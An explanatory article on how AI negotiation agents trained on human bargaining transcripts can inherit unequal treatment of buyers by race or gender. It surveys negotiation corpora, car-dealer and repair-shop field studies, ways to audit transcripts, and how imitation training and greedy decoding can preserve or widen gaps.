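# Bias and discrimination in negotiation systems trained on human transcripts

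## How a system learns to bargain from human transcripts

A negotiation system is a computer program that bargains over prices or contract terms on behalf of a person or a firm. Many such programs learn partly from transcripts of people bargaining with each other. A seller in these transcripts may open higher or hold out longer with some buyers because of their names or the way they write, and a program that learns to bargain from the seller's messages can also learn to treat buyers differently. How likely this is depends on what the transcripts contain and how the program is trained on them.

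In what follows, "agent" means the program, "principal" means the person or firm it negotiates for or advises, and "counterpart" means the other party to the negotiation, human or machine.

### The vocabulary of bargaining

Suppose someone advertises a used bicycle for $180 but would accept as little as $100. An interested buyer would pay up to $160, and neither knows the other's limit. The buyer asks if the seller would take $90. The seller replies that the tyres are new and suggests $165. "I could do $120 and pick it up today," the buyer writes. The seller answers, "Make it $140 and it's yours," and the buyer agrees.

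The seller's $100 and the buyer's $160 are their reservation prices, the worst price at which each would still rather deal than walk away, or end the talks with no deal. The buyer should walk away if the seller will not go below $161. The $60 between the two reservation prices is the surplus, which the agreed price divides. At $140, the seller gets $40 more than the minimum and the buyer pays $20 less than the maximum, so the seller gets two-thirds of the surplus. The buyer's opening offer was $90, and the seller's was the advertised $180. Each later move towards the other side's price is a concession. The buyer conceded $50 in all and the seller $40.

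Both parties in a negotiation have reason to hide their limits. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, a paper on the ethics of negotiating chatbots, gives an example in which the buyer will pay up to $160 and the seller will accept as little as $100. If each knew the other's limit, the seller would insist on $160 and the buyer on $100, and the talks would break down. People therefore signal their limits indirectly. From an offer of $120, the seller learns that the buyer will pay at least that much, and can estimate from the size of the next concession how much room is left. Much of the skill in bargaining lies in guessing the other side's limit from signals like these, and negotiators may also base their guesses on who the other person seems to be.

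When a buyer and seller negotiate only the price, each extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this distributive negotiation and contrasts it with integrative negotiation, in which both sides can gain by trading one issue for another. Suppose the seller has a spare lock that is worth $5 to the seller and $25 to the buyer. Adding it to the sale raises the surplus from $60 to $80. Unequal treatment is harder to spot in such deals because two buyers who pay the same price may get different extras.

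### What a negotiation corpus records

A negotiation corpus is a collection of recorded negotiation dialogues, sometimes with their outcomes and facts about the speakers. Two corpora shaped the early research.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory, introduced the DealOrNoDeal dataset in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). They hired workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. Two workers saw the same five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) and had to agree by text message on who got what. Each had a private list of values under which the whole pool was worth 10 points, and the lists differed, so one might care only about the book while the other wanted the hats. After ten turns they could give up, for zero points each. Workers earned 15 cents a dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximal score. The researchers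 collected 5,808 short dialogues, about 80% of which ended in agreement. From each dialogue, a model receives the objects, one worker's values, the words and the final division, but no information about who the workers were.

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, wanted something closer to a real sale. They based their corpus, CraigslistBargain, on 1,402 San Francisco Bay Area advertisements from the classified-ads site Craigslist, covering housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. Mechanical Turk workers played buyer and seller in 6,682 dialogues. Both saw the listing price, and the buyer also got a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it, which for a $180 bicycle would be $90, $126 or $162.

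A buyer's target price can differ from their reservation price, the most they would pay. A buyer told to aim for $126 might happily settle at $150. Sellers in CraigslistBargain had no assigned minimum, and for some of their models He and colleagues set it at 70% of the listing price. Researchers can therefore compare a buyer's deal with the target or listing price, but they cannot calculate the buyer's share of the true surplus.

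The workers could embellish. In lines that He and colleagues print, one buyer pleads for a lower price because the item is for a sick mother, and another mentions a daughter who delivers lemonade. Such remarks are cues, meaning anything in a conversation that signals group membership, such as a name, a pronoun, a dialect or a stated fact. A corpus can contain many cues even when it has no column for the speaker's sex or age.

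The survey by Zhan and colleagues lists later collections, including job interviews (2,639 dialogues) and CaSiNo (1,030 dialogues about dividing up items). In most of these, the participants were acting out a task. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead drew 11,130 dialogues from actual sales on Xianyu, Alibaba's large second-hand marketplace in China. Those buyers and sellers had their own money at stake, so the records are a better guide to how people treat each other, but they are also more sensitive to hold.

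### The training routes

Imitation training is the most direct way to use a corpus. The model takes in the principal's goals and the conversation so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training makes the word the human negotiator wrote more probable by minimising the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}, g), where x_t is the next word and g the goals. The sum includes no term for the quality of the deal. According to He and colleagues, the result is mimicry of average human behaviour, and Lewis and colleagues found their imitators "overly willing to compromise". Against people, the imitators averaged 4.7 points out of 10 and their human counterparts 5.8.

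Reinforcement learning rewards the model for the results of its own attempts. Since thousands of practice negotiations with people would be slow and expensive, the partner is usually another model. Lewis and colleagues started from their imitator, let it bargain with a frozen copy of itself, and strengthened the choices that led to high scores. They kept the copy fixed because updating both made the language drift away from English that people would use. For the same reason, they returned to the human dialogues for one update after every four rounds of reinforcement. Skill against a simulated partner is weak evidence of how an agent will deal with people. The trained agent beat the imitator by 7.1 points to 4.2, but against people it averaged 4.3, below the imitator's 4.7. Although it did slightly better in the deals it closed, it closed fewer of them.

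The choice of reward determines how the agent learns to bargain. He et al. tried three rewards on the same system: the agent's own gain, equality between the two sides, and the length of the conversation. They also split the system in two, with one part choosing the move (say, a counteroffer of $140) and the other putting it into words. A developer can then override the learned price with a hand-written rule, such as splitting the difference.

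Recent work drops the corpus from this step. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer on 802 products against a simulated seller that could never sell below its cost. The reward for a completed deal is R = (B − P) / |B − C|, where B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the price. For the bicycle, B is $160 and C is $100, so a price of $140 earns 20/60, or 0.33, and a price of $110 earns 0.83. Failing to reach a deal earns zero, and an offer above the budget loses the buyer a full point. The model began by opening close to its budget. It then moved to very low opening offers, went through a period of deadlocks, and learned to support low offers with persuasion, until it captured more surplus than models over ten times its size. The training used no human dialogues or ratings, but the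 underlying general language model had learned its English from text that people wrote.

Other experiments from 2026 change the setup. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trains a small model as buyer, seller, or both at once, and *Learning to Sell* (2026) gives the seller a catalogue of interchangeable items. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller faces three possible buyers for one product. Before training, the seller did no better than chance at identifying the buyer who valued the item most. In one example after training, it gauged the interest of all three, sold to the buyer who valued the item most, and kept about 85% of the gap between its cost and the list price.

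In preference training, the developer takes two replies to the same message, or two whole negotiations from the same starting point, marks one as better, and trains the model to make the better one more probable. The developer can judge by outcome, so if one version of the seller's reply led to a price of $140 and the other to $120, the first is marked as better. Human raters can also judge the replies, which is how chat models learn their general manners. Liu and colleagues note that this training usually aims for helpfulness and safety. They cite findings that models trained this way are too polite and too ready to concede, which makes them a poor starting point for a negotiator. A developer who builds on a chat model inherits those raters' preferences, even if the raters were never asked about bargaining.

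Fine-tuning means further training a general language model on a smaller, specialised dataset. It can use any of the methods above, of which imitation is the simplest. Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally (2024) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on DealOrNoDeal for *AgreeMate*, a student project at the University of Maryland. They produced a buyer, a seller and a generalist, and tested them on scenarios from CraigslistBargain. A model fine-tuned this way learns from human bargaining twice, first in the general text used for its original training and then in the negotiation transcripts.

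### Systems in use

By 2025 and 2026, few developers were training an imitator from scratch. Researchers had moved to reinforcement learning and to prompting, in which a general model gets written instructions and no further training. They still based tests on the designs of the old corpora. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (November 2026) gives its prompted buyer a listing price and a private target, the same two numbers that He and colleagues gave their workers in 2018.

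The Xianyu agent, as Kong and colleagues describe it, also relies on prompting. One module extracts the buyer's latest offer from the chat, another picks the next move, and a third writes the message. When the move calls for a price, the program draws one at random from a range that depends on the buyer's offer and the seller's floor. Human transcripts influence the agent indirectly. A language model summarised real negotiations into a short list of persuasive techniques, including creating urgency and appealing to a shared identity, and the agent picks from the list at random on each turn. Thousands of sellers tried it. In the developers' own evaluation, 69% of the agent's negotiations ended in a sale, compared with 55% for a plainly prompted model.

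*Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from Alibaba and three universities, used 10,000 real marketplace dialogues to catalogue buyers' intentions, then tested whether models could recognise them. The best model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of only 55%. An agent that misreads buyers this often may misread some kinds of people more than others, though the test did not examine this. It is unclear how many people bargain with the Xianyu agent. Fan (2025), in *Alibaba's secondhand goods platform employs AI*, reports that 45 million customers use the site's AI functions, but those include search and price guidance.

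Walmart's system for negotiating with suppliers has a different design. As MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* explains, Walmart's buyers first decide which trade-offs they will accept, such as a discount in return for earlier payment. The chatbot then offers the alternatives to a person at the supplier, and its results are deterministic within those limits. It can run 2,000 negotiations at once. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that no human at Walmart approves deals for cheap, frequently bought goods. Pactum makes the software, and Procurement Magazine (2026) describes its use at Walmart as large-scale, covering payment terms and price discounts. Pactum says more than 50 large companies put $55 billion of spending through its system.

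A chatbot of this kind follows rules rather than copying a human negotiator's habits, so the more likely danger is a rule that happens to work less well for some suppliers. But the distinction between following rules and learning is not always clear. Revilla and Saenz write that at Maersk, the Danish shipping company, the system got better prices the more rounds it had negotiated with a particular supplier.

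Consumers also meet such agents. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions Nibble, a bot that shoppers at the clothing retailer ASOS can haggle with. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bought and sold belongings for the company's staff, following instructions that Claude drew from an interview with each person. The models closed 186 deals in a week of December 2025, according to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*.

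### Three problems called bias

An agent may give some counterparts worse terms than others. If the bicycle seller's agent settles at $130 with men and $145 with women, though all of them would have paid up to $160, each woman pays $15 more for reasons unrelated to the bicycle or her budget.

An agent may also serve some principals worse than others. VPNCentral reports that in Project Deal, people whose agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 did better than those whose agents ran on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and many did not notice. This gap came from the quality of the model, not the person's group. A similar gap would arise between groups if one group could more often afford the better agent, or if the same agent bargained less hard for principals who wrote in a certain dialect.

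Finally, an agent may have learned only one population's way of bargaining. The workers whose negotiations make up the DealOrNoDeal dataset all lived in the United States. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* argues that North Americans expect each other to bluff about their limits, while Scandinavians are more likely to expect honesty from the start. Fu and colleagues cite a related finding that, with current language models, the average opening offer and the division of the surplus change with the language of the prompt.

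These problems can make each other worse. Suppose a buyer states a true limit of $120, and the agent, trained on people who bluff, treats it as an opening move and keeps pushing. The buyer either overpays or leaves, and an agent that learned one population's habits has given another population worse terms. *AgreeMate* uses "bias" in another sense, as a score for whether a price favours the buyer or the seller, which has nothing to do with groups.

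### Kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of their group membership. The seller's agent does this if a woman's name in the chat makes it hold out for a higher price.

Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral leaves one group worse off. For example, if an agent gives a discount to anyone who collects the bicycle the same evening, parents with small children will get it less often. Such rules often work through a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with group membership and can stand in for it, as a postcode can for ethnicity.

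Statistical discrimination means treating individuals according to the real or supposed average of their group. It need not involve dislike, since the agent or its owner may care only about profit. People disagree about whether an accurate average excuses it. The seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* found its best customer by questioning each buyer. It would have engaged in statistical discrimination if it had instead guessed from the buyers' names who would pay most.

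## Checking the transcripts for unequal treatment

Before training an agent on recorded negotiations, a developer should check whether the negotiators treated some counterparts worse than others. Field experiments show how large such differences can be in ordinary trade and at what point in the bargaining they appear.

### Evidence from real sellers

The best-known evidence comes from car dealers. For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent 38 testers to bargain at 153 randomly chosen dealerships around Chicago. Two testers visited each dealership, usually within a few days of each other, and bargained for the same model. One was always a white man, and the other was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man. This is called a paired test, a comparison of negotiations that are alike except for the cue.

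Ayres and Siegelman tried to make the testers alike. All were between 28 and 32, with three or four years of education after high school. They wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and told the dealer that they could arrange their own financing. They followed a script in which they got a first offer from the dealer, waited five minutes, and countered with an estimate of what the car had cost the dealership. After that, some testers split the difference between the last two offers, while others raised their own offer each time by 20% of the gap between it and the sticker price. The test ended when the dealer tried to accept an offer or refused to keep bargaining. The testers did not know that the study was about discrimination, or that anyone else would visit the same dealer.

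The results, as the dealer's average profit on each offer, were as follows.

| Tester | Tests | Profit on first offer | Profit on final offer | Dealer's concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 153 | $1,019 | $564 | $455 (45%) |
| White women | 53 | $1,127 | $657 | $471 (42%) |
| Black women | 60 | $1,337 | $975 | $362 (27%) |
| Black men | 40 | $1,954 | $1,665 | $289 (15%) |

In their final offers, dealers asked Black men for about $1,100 more than white men, and Black women for about $410 more. The $92 gap for white women was not statistically significant. In 43.5% of the pairs, the dealer's first offer to the white man was better than the final offer the other tester got after bargaining for an average of 45 minutes. Dealers opened highest with Black men and conceded least to them, although the differences in concessions were not significant on their own.

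The study had only five Black male testers, whose personal manner might explain part of the gap, but Ayres and Siegelman checked whether individual testers got unusual results and found little sign of it. The ranking of the groups is less certain. In an earlier test, which Ayres (1995) summarises in the *Michigan Law Review*, Black women fared worst, with markups more than three times those of white men, who did best in both tests.

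Ayres, Banaji and Jolls (2015) acknowledge in *Race effects on eBay* that a tester study with live people can never fully rule out differences in manner that go along with race. They avoided this problem by auctioning baseball cards online with photographs that showed bidders only a light-skinned or dark-skinned hand holding each card. According to *Implicit and Explicit Bias*, the Harvard Program on Negotiation's summary of research on race in bargaining, the cards in the dark-skinned hand sold for about 20% less, although they were worth more overall. The experiment tested auctions, however, not negotiations.

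Ayres and Siegelman found some support for statistical discrimination as an explanation of the car dealers' behaviour, but their data did not strongly favour any one explanation. A dealer who guesses reservation prices by group might discriminate because he expects a few more Black buyers to accept a very high markup, even if he does not think Black buyers will pay more on average. Those few sales could matter because some dealerships may earn up to half their profit on a tenth of their sales.

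The seller's race made no detectable difference. Black testers did no better at minority-owned dealerships or with Black salesmen, though the sample included few such dealerships. The Harvard Program on Negotiation describes a similar result from the rental site Airbnb, where researchers wrote to 6,400 hosts under different names. Both Black and white hosts were more willing to accept guests with white-sounding names, except that Black women did not discriminate against other Black women. Developers should therefore not assume that a corpus is free of unequal treatment just because its sellers are diverse.

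Real buyers may fare differently from testers, since they can shop around and don't have to follow a script. In *Consumer Information and Price Discrimination*, Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso studied a large set of actual car sales and found that Black and Hispanic customers who bought offline paid about 2% more than others. Differences in income, education and search costs accounted for 65% of that premium, which leaves about 0.7% of the price unexplained. They found no evidence of statistical discrimination by race.

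### When the gap shrinks

Gaps by gender look smaller than gaps by race in these studies and depend more on circumstances. In *Repairing the Damage* (2013), by Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer, four men and five women at a call centre phoned repair shops to ask the price of a new radiator for a 2003 Toyota Camry. The average price for the job was about $365. Some callers mentioned that figure, some mentioned an inflated $510, and some said they had no idea what it should cost.

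Shops quoted women higher prices than men only when callers had no idea what the price should be. When callers named a price, even a wrong one, the gap disappeared. Busse and colleagues infer that the shops expected women to accept higher prices and dropped that assumption when they had better information. The higher quotes would then reflect statistical discrimination rather than dislike of women.

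If the quote was above the figure in their script, callers then asked the shop to match that figure, or $365 if they had named no price. Only 26% of these requests won any reduction, but women were 10 percentage points more likely than men to get one. Someone who checked only the opening quotes would conclude that the shops were biased against women, but would conclude the opposite from the concessions alone. Averaging over all the calls would also hide that the gap in quotes came from uninformed callers.

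Information seems to matter in salary negotiations too. The Harvard Program on Negotiation describes a study by Seidel, Polzer and Stewart of more than 3,000 starting-salary negotiations at an American technology company between 1985 and 1995. Recruits from racial minorities gained less over the company's first offer than white recruits did. Minority recruits who came through a friend at the company did about as well as white recruits, but fewer of them had such a friend. The researchers suggest that friends may have told recruits what the company was prepared to pay and made the hiring manager better disposed toward them.

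### Treatment and bargaining style

A price gap between two groups can arise because sellers treat them differently even though the groups bargain alike, or because the groups bargain differently and sellers apply the same rule to everyone.

If the seller of the bicycle advertised at $180 always settles halfway between that price and the buyer's first offer, a buyer who opens at $90 pays $135 and one who opens at $110 pays $145. Women will then pay more on average if they open at $110 more often than men, even though the seller applies the same rule to everyone. But if everyone opens at $90 and the seller settles at $135 with men and $145 with women, the $10 gap is a difference in treatment.

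Scripts separate the two causes by fixing what the buyer says. A corpus of ordinary negotiations has no script, so the inspector has to use the order of events. A seller's first price is the most useful evidence when it comes before the buyer has said much, because the buyer's bargaining style has had little chance to affect it. Ayres and Siegelman considered the dealer's first offer an especially well-controlled test for this reason. For later moves, the inspector can compare replies to similar messages, such as all replies to a first offer of 50% to 60% of the advertised price.

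This works less well for tone, because people copy each other. In the campsite negotiations in *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), the amounts of small talk from the two participants had a correlation of 0.77. If women in a corpus receive friendlier messages than men, the reason may be that they wrote friendlier ones themselves.

A buyer's speaking style may also affect the price when the seller doesn't know what group the buyer belongs to. Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023), in *Language of Bargaining*, recorded people haggling over the price of a house and looked for words that predicted who got the better deal. Buyers who said things like "mhm" and "yep" early on tended to do worse, perhaps because they were letting the seller lead. The prediction was weak, at best 63% accurate in a sample of 119 negotiations, and it does not show that the words caused the result. If they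 did, any group that talks this way more often would pay more.

Adjusting for every such difference between buyers can hide some of the unequal treatment. Suppose women open at $110 because sellers have brushed off their lower offers in the past. Comparing only buyers with the same opening offer then leaves out part of the harm that treatment caused. It is better to report the gap both before and after adjustment, and to list what was adjusted for.

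### Who is in the corpus, and what could they see?

CaSiNo is a good corpus to practise on because its makers recorded who took part. They hired workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paired them at random to play neighbours on a campsite. Each pair had to divide three packages each of food, water and firewood by text chat. Each worker had a randomly assigned order of priority for the three items, and a package was worth 5 points if it was their first priority, 4 if it was their second and 3 if it was their third. A worker who got every package would score 36, and if either worker walked away, both scored 5. Workers earned $2 plus 8.33 cents per point.

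Before the negotiation, the workers gave their age, gender, ethnicity and education and took two short personality tests. The corpus has 1,030 dialogues between 846 people (472 women, 372 men and two who chose another category), whose average age was 37. *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (Chawla, Clever and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up paper on the same data, gives the ethnic make-up as 73.9% White, 8.7% Asian American, 8.6% Black, 4.1% Hispanic or Latino, 1.5% Native or Islander and the rest other.

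An inspector should count people as well as dialogues, since a few busy participants can dominate a corpus, and should check that all the participants were human. The 4,061 participants in *KODIS*, a corpus by Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), came from more than 75 countries and argued over a basketball jersey that the buyer said was the wrong one. Anyone who had waited seven minutes without finding a partner was paired with the language model GPT-4, which the researchers implied was human. Among disputes involving Americans, 498 were with GPT-4 and 942 were with another person. Anyone using the corpus to study how people treat each other has to remove the model's messages first.

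The next question is whether the speakers could see or guess each other's group. CaSiNo's participants communicated only by text and a few emoticons, so they couldn't see or hear each other, but they could learn about each other from the stories they told. The instructions told them to argue from personal experience, and one participant mentioned arthritis, another a lot of medicine, and another two hungry teenage boys. In the 396 dialogues that the researchers labelled by hand, 409 messages appealed to the needs of someone else, such as children. A search of this corpus only for signs of race and gender will miss these cues to age, health and family.

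Heddaya and colleagues kept their participants anonymous and had them turn their cameras off, but the buyer and seller spoke over Zoom, so each could hear the other's voice and accent. In one printed excerpt, the buyer begins by giving a name. Each participant played the same role twice with different partners, once by voice and once by typing only numbers, which gave no such cues. If women paid more than men by voice but not when typing numbers, that would suggest that something in the conversation was responsible, either the cues or the way people talked.

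Chawla, Clever and colleagues point out that many corpora, including DealOrNoDeal and CraigslistBargain, have no demographic data. An inspector can still look for cues in the text, but cannot compare demographic groups directly.

When business records don't state people's gender, researchers can use names to infer it. Prabhakaran and Rambow (2017), in *Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power*, used a partly automatic method to assign a gender to about 23,000 people who had written some 97,000 emails in the archive of the American energy company Enron. They found that people showed power differently depending on their own gender and the gender of those they were writing to. A model trained on similar correspondence has access to the same clues about gender.

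Labels of this kind contain errors, which make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a corpus has as many women as men and the method mislabels 10% of each. A tenth of the people in each labelled group then belong in the other, and a true gap of $15 shows up as $12.

### What to compare

With the groups known, the inspector compares how they fared while holding the item and the role fixed. A simple model for this is

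y = a(item) + b × group + error

where y is the outcome, a(item) is a separate baseline for each item on sale, and group is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other. The number b is the average gap between two people bargaining over the same thing. Ayres and Siegelman did much the same when they gave each pair of visits its own baseline, so that a dealership with high prices in general could not distort the result. Buyers and sellers need separate comparisons, because a high price is good for one and bad for the other.

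The field studies suggest running the comparison on several outcomes:

- **Openings.** In the bicycle sale, the seller's first counteroffer was $165, or 92% of the advertised price. Percentages make it possible to pool bicycles with sofas.
- **Concessions.** How far did the seller come down, and in reply to what?
- **Deal rates.** A comparison of prices leaves out everyone who gave up. Only 36 of CaSiNo's dialogues ended with someone walking away, too few to say much about groups. About 18% of the disputes in KODIS did.
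- **Final prices or points.** These are only comparable if the goals were. CaSiNo assigned priorities at random, so no group had easier goals on average. In KODIS, participants divided 100 points among the issues themselves, and a gap in their scores may mean only that they wanted different things.
- **Tone.** This includes politeness, anger, sympathy and the reasons given for a refusal.

Tone is the hardest of these to measure fairly. Hale and colleagues used a language model to score emotions in KODIS and trained a predictor on disputes between Americans. The scores explained 24% of the variation in how satisfied other Americans felt afterwards, but only 5% for disputes between South Africans. The researchers cannot tell whether the language model misread South African anger or whether anger works differently in South Africa. Either way, an inspector who relies on such scores may find a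 gap between groups that comes from the scoring.

Human labels can also be unreliable. CaSiNo's three annotators agreed well on what counted as small talk (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on empathy (0.42), and the researchers left empathy out of their analysis. Automatic transcription of recorded speech is another source of error. Heddaya and colleagues relied on it and cite earlier research that found it less accurate for some racial groups than others.

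Checking five outcomes across four group comparisons takes twenty tests. At the usual 5% threshold, one test on average will look significant by chance, so the inspector should decide beforehand which tests matter most.

### How small a gap could CaSiNo reveal?

If an inspection finds nothing, the corpus may be clean or it may simply be too small. A power calculation helps to tell which. Power is the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size when the gap is really there, and 80% is a common target. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest gap that a test can detect with 80% power is about

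d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target.

CaSiNo has 472 women and 372 men, which gives 2.80 × 0.069, or about 0.19 standard deviations. It has 625 White participants and about 73 Black ones, which gives 2.80 × 0.124, or about 0.35. On the 1-to-5 scale for satisfaction with the deal, these come to about 0.20 and 0.36 of a point. The second figure is larger mostly because there are so few Black participants, and adding another thousand White participants would hardly reduce it.

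In the car study, the gaps in final offers were about 0.14 standard deviations for white women, 0.55 for Black women and 1.4 for Black men. CaSiNo is large enough to reveal gaps the size of those Black testers faced, but probably not one as small as the gap for white women. To detect a gap of 0.1 standard deviations reliably, a corpus would need about 1,570 people in each group.

This calculation counts each person once. The 1,030 dialogues have 2,060 places, so the average participant filled 2.4 of them. Treating every place as a separate person would lower the detectable gender gap to about 0.12. That figure is too optimistic, because someone who drives a hard bargain in one dialogue will probably do so in the next. The two people in a dialogue are not independent either, since how much each liked the other had a correlation of 0.34. The true limit is probably between 0.12 and 0.19.

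Testing how people treat a particular group is harder still. With random pairing, only about 130 of the dialogues would be between a White and a Black participant, and the Black participants in those dialogues would all come from the same group of about 73 people.

More varied prices also make a gap harder to find. In the house negotiations, the buyer's reservation price was $235,000 and the seller's was $225,000, leaving a surplus of $10,000 to divide. Agreed prices had a standard deviation of $10,400 when people typed numbers and only $3,100 when they talked. If the buyers had the same mix of women and men as the whole study (60% and 38%), a gap of about $1,400 between women's and men's prices could be detected in the spoken round. In the numbers-only round, the gap would have to be about $4,200, or two-fifths of the surplus, even though that round had more deals.

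### What is known about these corpora

No published study appears to compare prices or points by demographic group for any of these corpora. Heddaya and colleagues surveyed their participants' gender, race, age and income but report no results by group. The main text of KODIS compares emotions by country but does not compare outcomes by gender. The paper that introduced CaSiNo lists an analysis by demographic group as planned work.

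The closest thing to a check for unequal treatment is a result in the follow-up by Chawla, Clever and colleagues. Women were more satisfied with their deals than men (t = 3.6) and liked their partners more (t = 4.1), while ethnicity made no significant difference to either. This does not show that women got better deals, since people can be pleased with a poor one. The gap in satisfaction is also small. The paper's regressions used about 2,012 rows, so many people appear in them more than once. If the comparison by gender used the same rows, the gap is about 0.16 standard deviations, which is below the 0.19 needed for reliable detection in this corpus when each person counts once.

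The ethics statement for CaSiNo lists the main moral concerns in research on human negotiation as emotional manipulation, deception, bias and misrepresentation, and adds that "these ethical concerns may creep into the automated systems" that learn from such data. It recommends being open about what the system is, keeping people involved in monitoring it, and giving users an easy way to reach the team behind it. *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation* (Chawla, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) repeats the warning and calls for extra precautions when a system adapts to the person it is dealing with. None of the papers tests whether an agent trained on CaSiNo treats anyone worse.

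### Laboratory chats and commercial logs

In laboratory chats, strangers who know little about each other type to each other for a small bonus and never meet again. Researchers also discourage open hostility. CaSiNo, for example, told participants not to use offensive or discriminatory language and removed dialogues that contained swear words. Such a corpus will probably contain less unequal treatment than real trade does. That makes it safer to learn from, but finding no unequal treatment in it is weak evidence about how people behave when they can see who they are dealing with.

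The greater risk with laboratory data is that the agent learns only one population's way of bargaining. Nearly three-quarters of CaSiNo's participants were White. In the house negotiations, 65% of participants were students and 64% were under 25. An inspector can see this problem from the participant survey, without comparing prices.

Commercial logs come from real customers, but they often include the customers' names, addresses and photographs, which the staff who wrote the messages could also see. They may also contain unequal treatment that no one would notice by reading the conversations. The Harvard Program on Negotiation describes the case of Honda's American finance company, which let car dealers add up to 2.25 percentage points to a borrower's interest rate without telling the borrower. According to the US Department of Justice, Black borrowers paid over $250 more across the life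 of a loan than white borrowers with similar credit, Latino borrowers over $200 more, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers over $150 more. In 2015 the company agreed to refund $24 million, without admitting wrongdoing. A dealer can be polite while adding such a markup, so the inspector needs the price records as well as the messages.

In a commercial log, the groups may also differ in what they buy, when they buy it and how well they know the market, because no one paired buyers and sellers at random. Such differences usually explain some of the gap, as they did for most of the 2% premium in car prices. The inspector can adjust for whatever the firm recorded, but a firm rarely knows how many other sellers a customer has tried.

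Some discrimination happens before a negotiation starts, so the transcripts don't show it. A host who turns down a guest because of the guest's name never discusses the price, and a bicycle seller who ignores certain buyers has no conversations with them to export. The seller's log then contains only the buyers he answered, who may all have paid similar prices. To find this kind of discrimination, an inspector has to ask for the enquiries that got no reply as well as the negotiations.

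## How training passes unequal treatment on to the agent

An agent trained on unequal bargaining may reproduce the gap in how the human negotiators treated buyers, narrow it, widen it, or treat buyers differently in ways that no seller in the corpus did. The result depends on the training method and on how the trained agent chooses its replies.

### Imitation

Suppose the sellers in a corpus of bicycle sales took $20 off the $180 price for buyers from group A but only $12 off for buyers from group B. A model trained to imitate the sellers predicts their messages from everything said so far, including the buyers' names, dialects and stories. It predicts more accurately if it gives $160 a higher probability after cues typical of group A, and $168 a higher probability after cues typical of group B. The model therefore learns the price difference whether or not the sellers had a good reason for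 it.

Deleting the names often removes only part of the gap. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the developer deletes every name, but a certain greeting remains that occurs in 80% of group B's conversations and 20% of group A's. Then 80% of the conversations with the greeting come from B, and the sellers' average concession in them is 0.8 × $12 + 0.2 × $20 = $13.60.

| Conversations | Share of A's | Share of B's | Average concession |
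|---|---|---|---|
| With the greeting | 20% | 80% | $13.60 |
| Without the greeting | 80% | 20% | $18.40 |

A model that is given the greeting but not the group learns these two averages. Buyers from A then get 0.2 × $13.60 + 0.8 × $18.40 = $17.44 on average, and buyers from B get 0.8 × $13.60 + 0.2 × $18.40 = $14.56. The gap between the groups falls from $8 to $2.88, so 36% of it remains.

The greeting is now a proxy for the group. Buyers from A who use it get $6.40 less than the human sellers gave them, and buyers from B who don't use it get $6.40 more.

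More of the gap remains when the text contains more clues to group membership. In general, the share of the gap that remains equals the share of the variation in group membership that the remaining text can predict. Two such phrases would leave 53% of the gap and three would leave 66%, provided that the phrases occur independently of each other within each group. Real conversations contain many such clues, including spelling, slang and the neighbourhood where the buyer wants to meet.

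These figures assume that the model learns the sellers' averages exactly. In a small corpus, a cue may occur too rarely for the model to learn anything from it. But a general language model may need fewer examples, because it has already learned from other text which names and expressions tend to go together.

Imitation can also affect the people an agent works for. If buyers from group B conceded more than other buyers in the transcripts, a model trained on the buyers' messages may concede more when the buyer it represents writes like someone from group B.

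### Choosing the likeliest reply

An imitation model assigns probabilities to possible replies, and the program then chooses one. If it draws replies at random according to those probabilities, it roughly reproduces how often the human sellers used each one. Always choosing the most likely reply can widen a gap in treatment between groups.

Suppose sellers in the transcripts answered low offers from group B with "the price is firm" 60% of the time and made a counteroffer otherwise. With group A, they refused 40% of the time. If a model trained on these transcripts can tell the groups apart, an agent that samples replies according to the model's probabilities keeps the difference of 20 percentage points. An agent that always picks the most likely reply refuses every low offer from group B and makes a counteroffer to every one from group A.

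Developers can also choose something in between by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours more likely replies. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The refusal rates then become 69% and 31%, a difference of 38 points.

The same mechanism applies to the greeting example. If every seller gave either $20 or $12 off, the most likely concession would be $12 in conversations with the greeting and $20 in those without it. A program that always picks the most likely figure would give buyers from A $18.40 off on average and buyers from B $13.60, so 60% of the original gap would remain instead of 36%.

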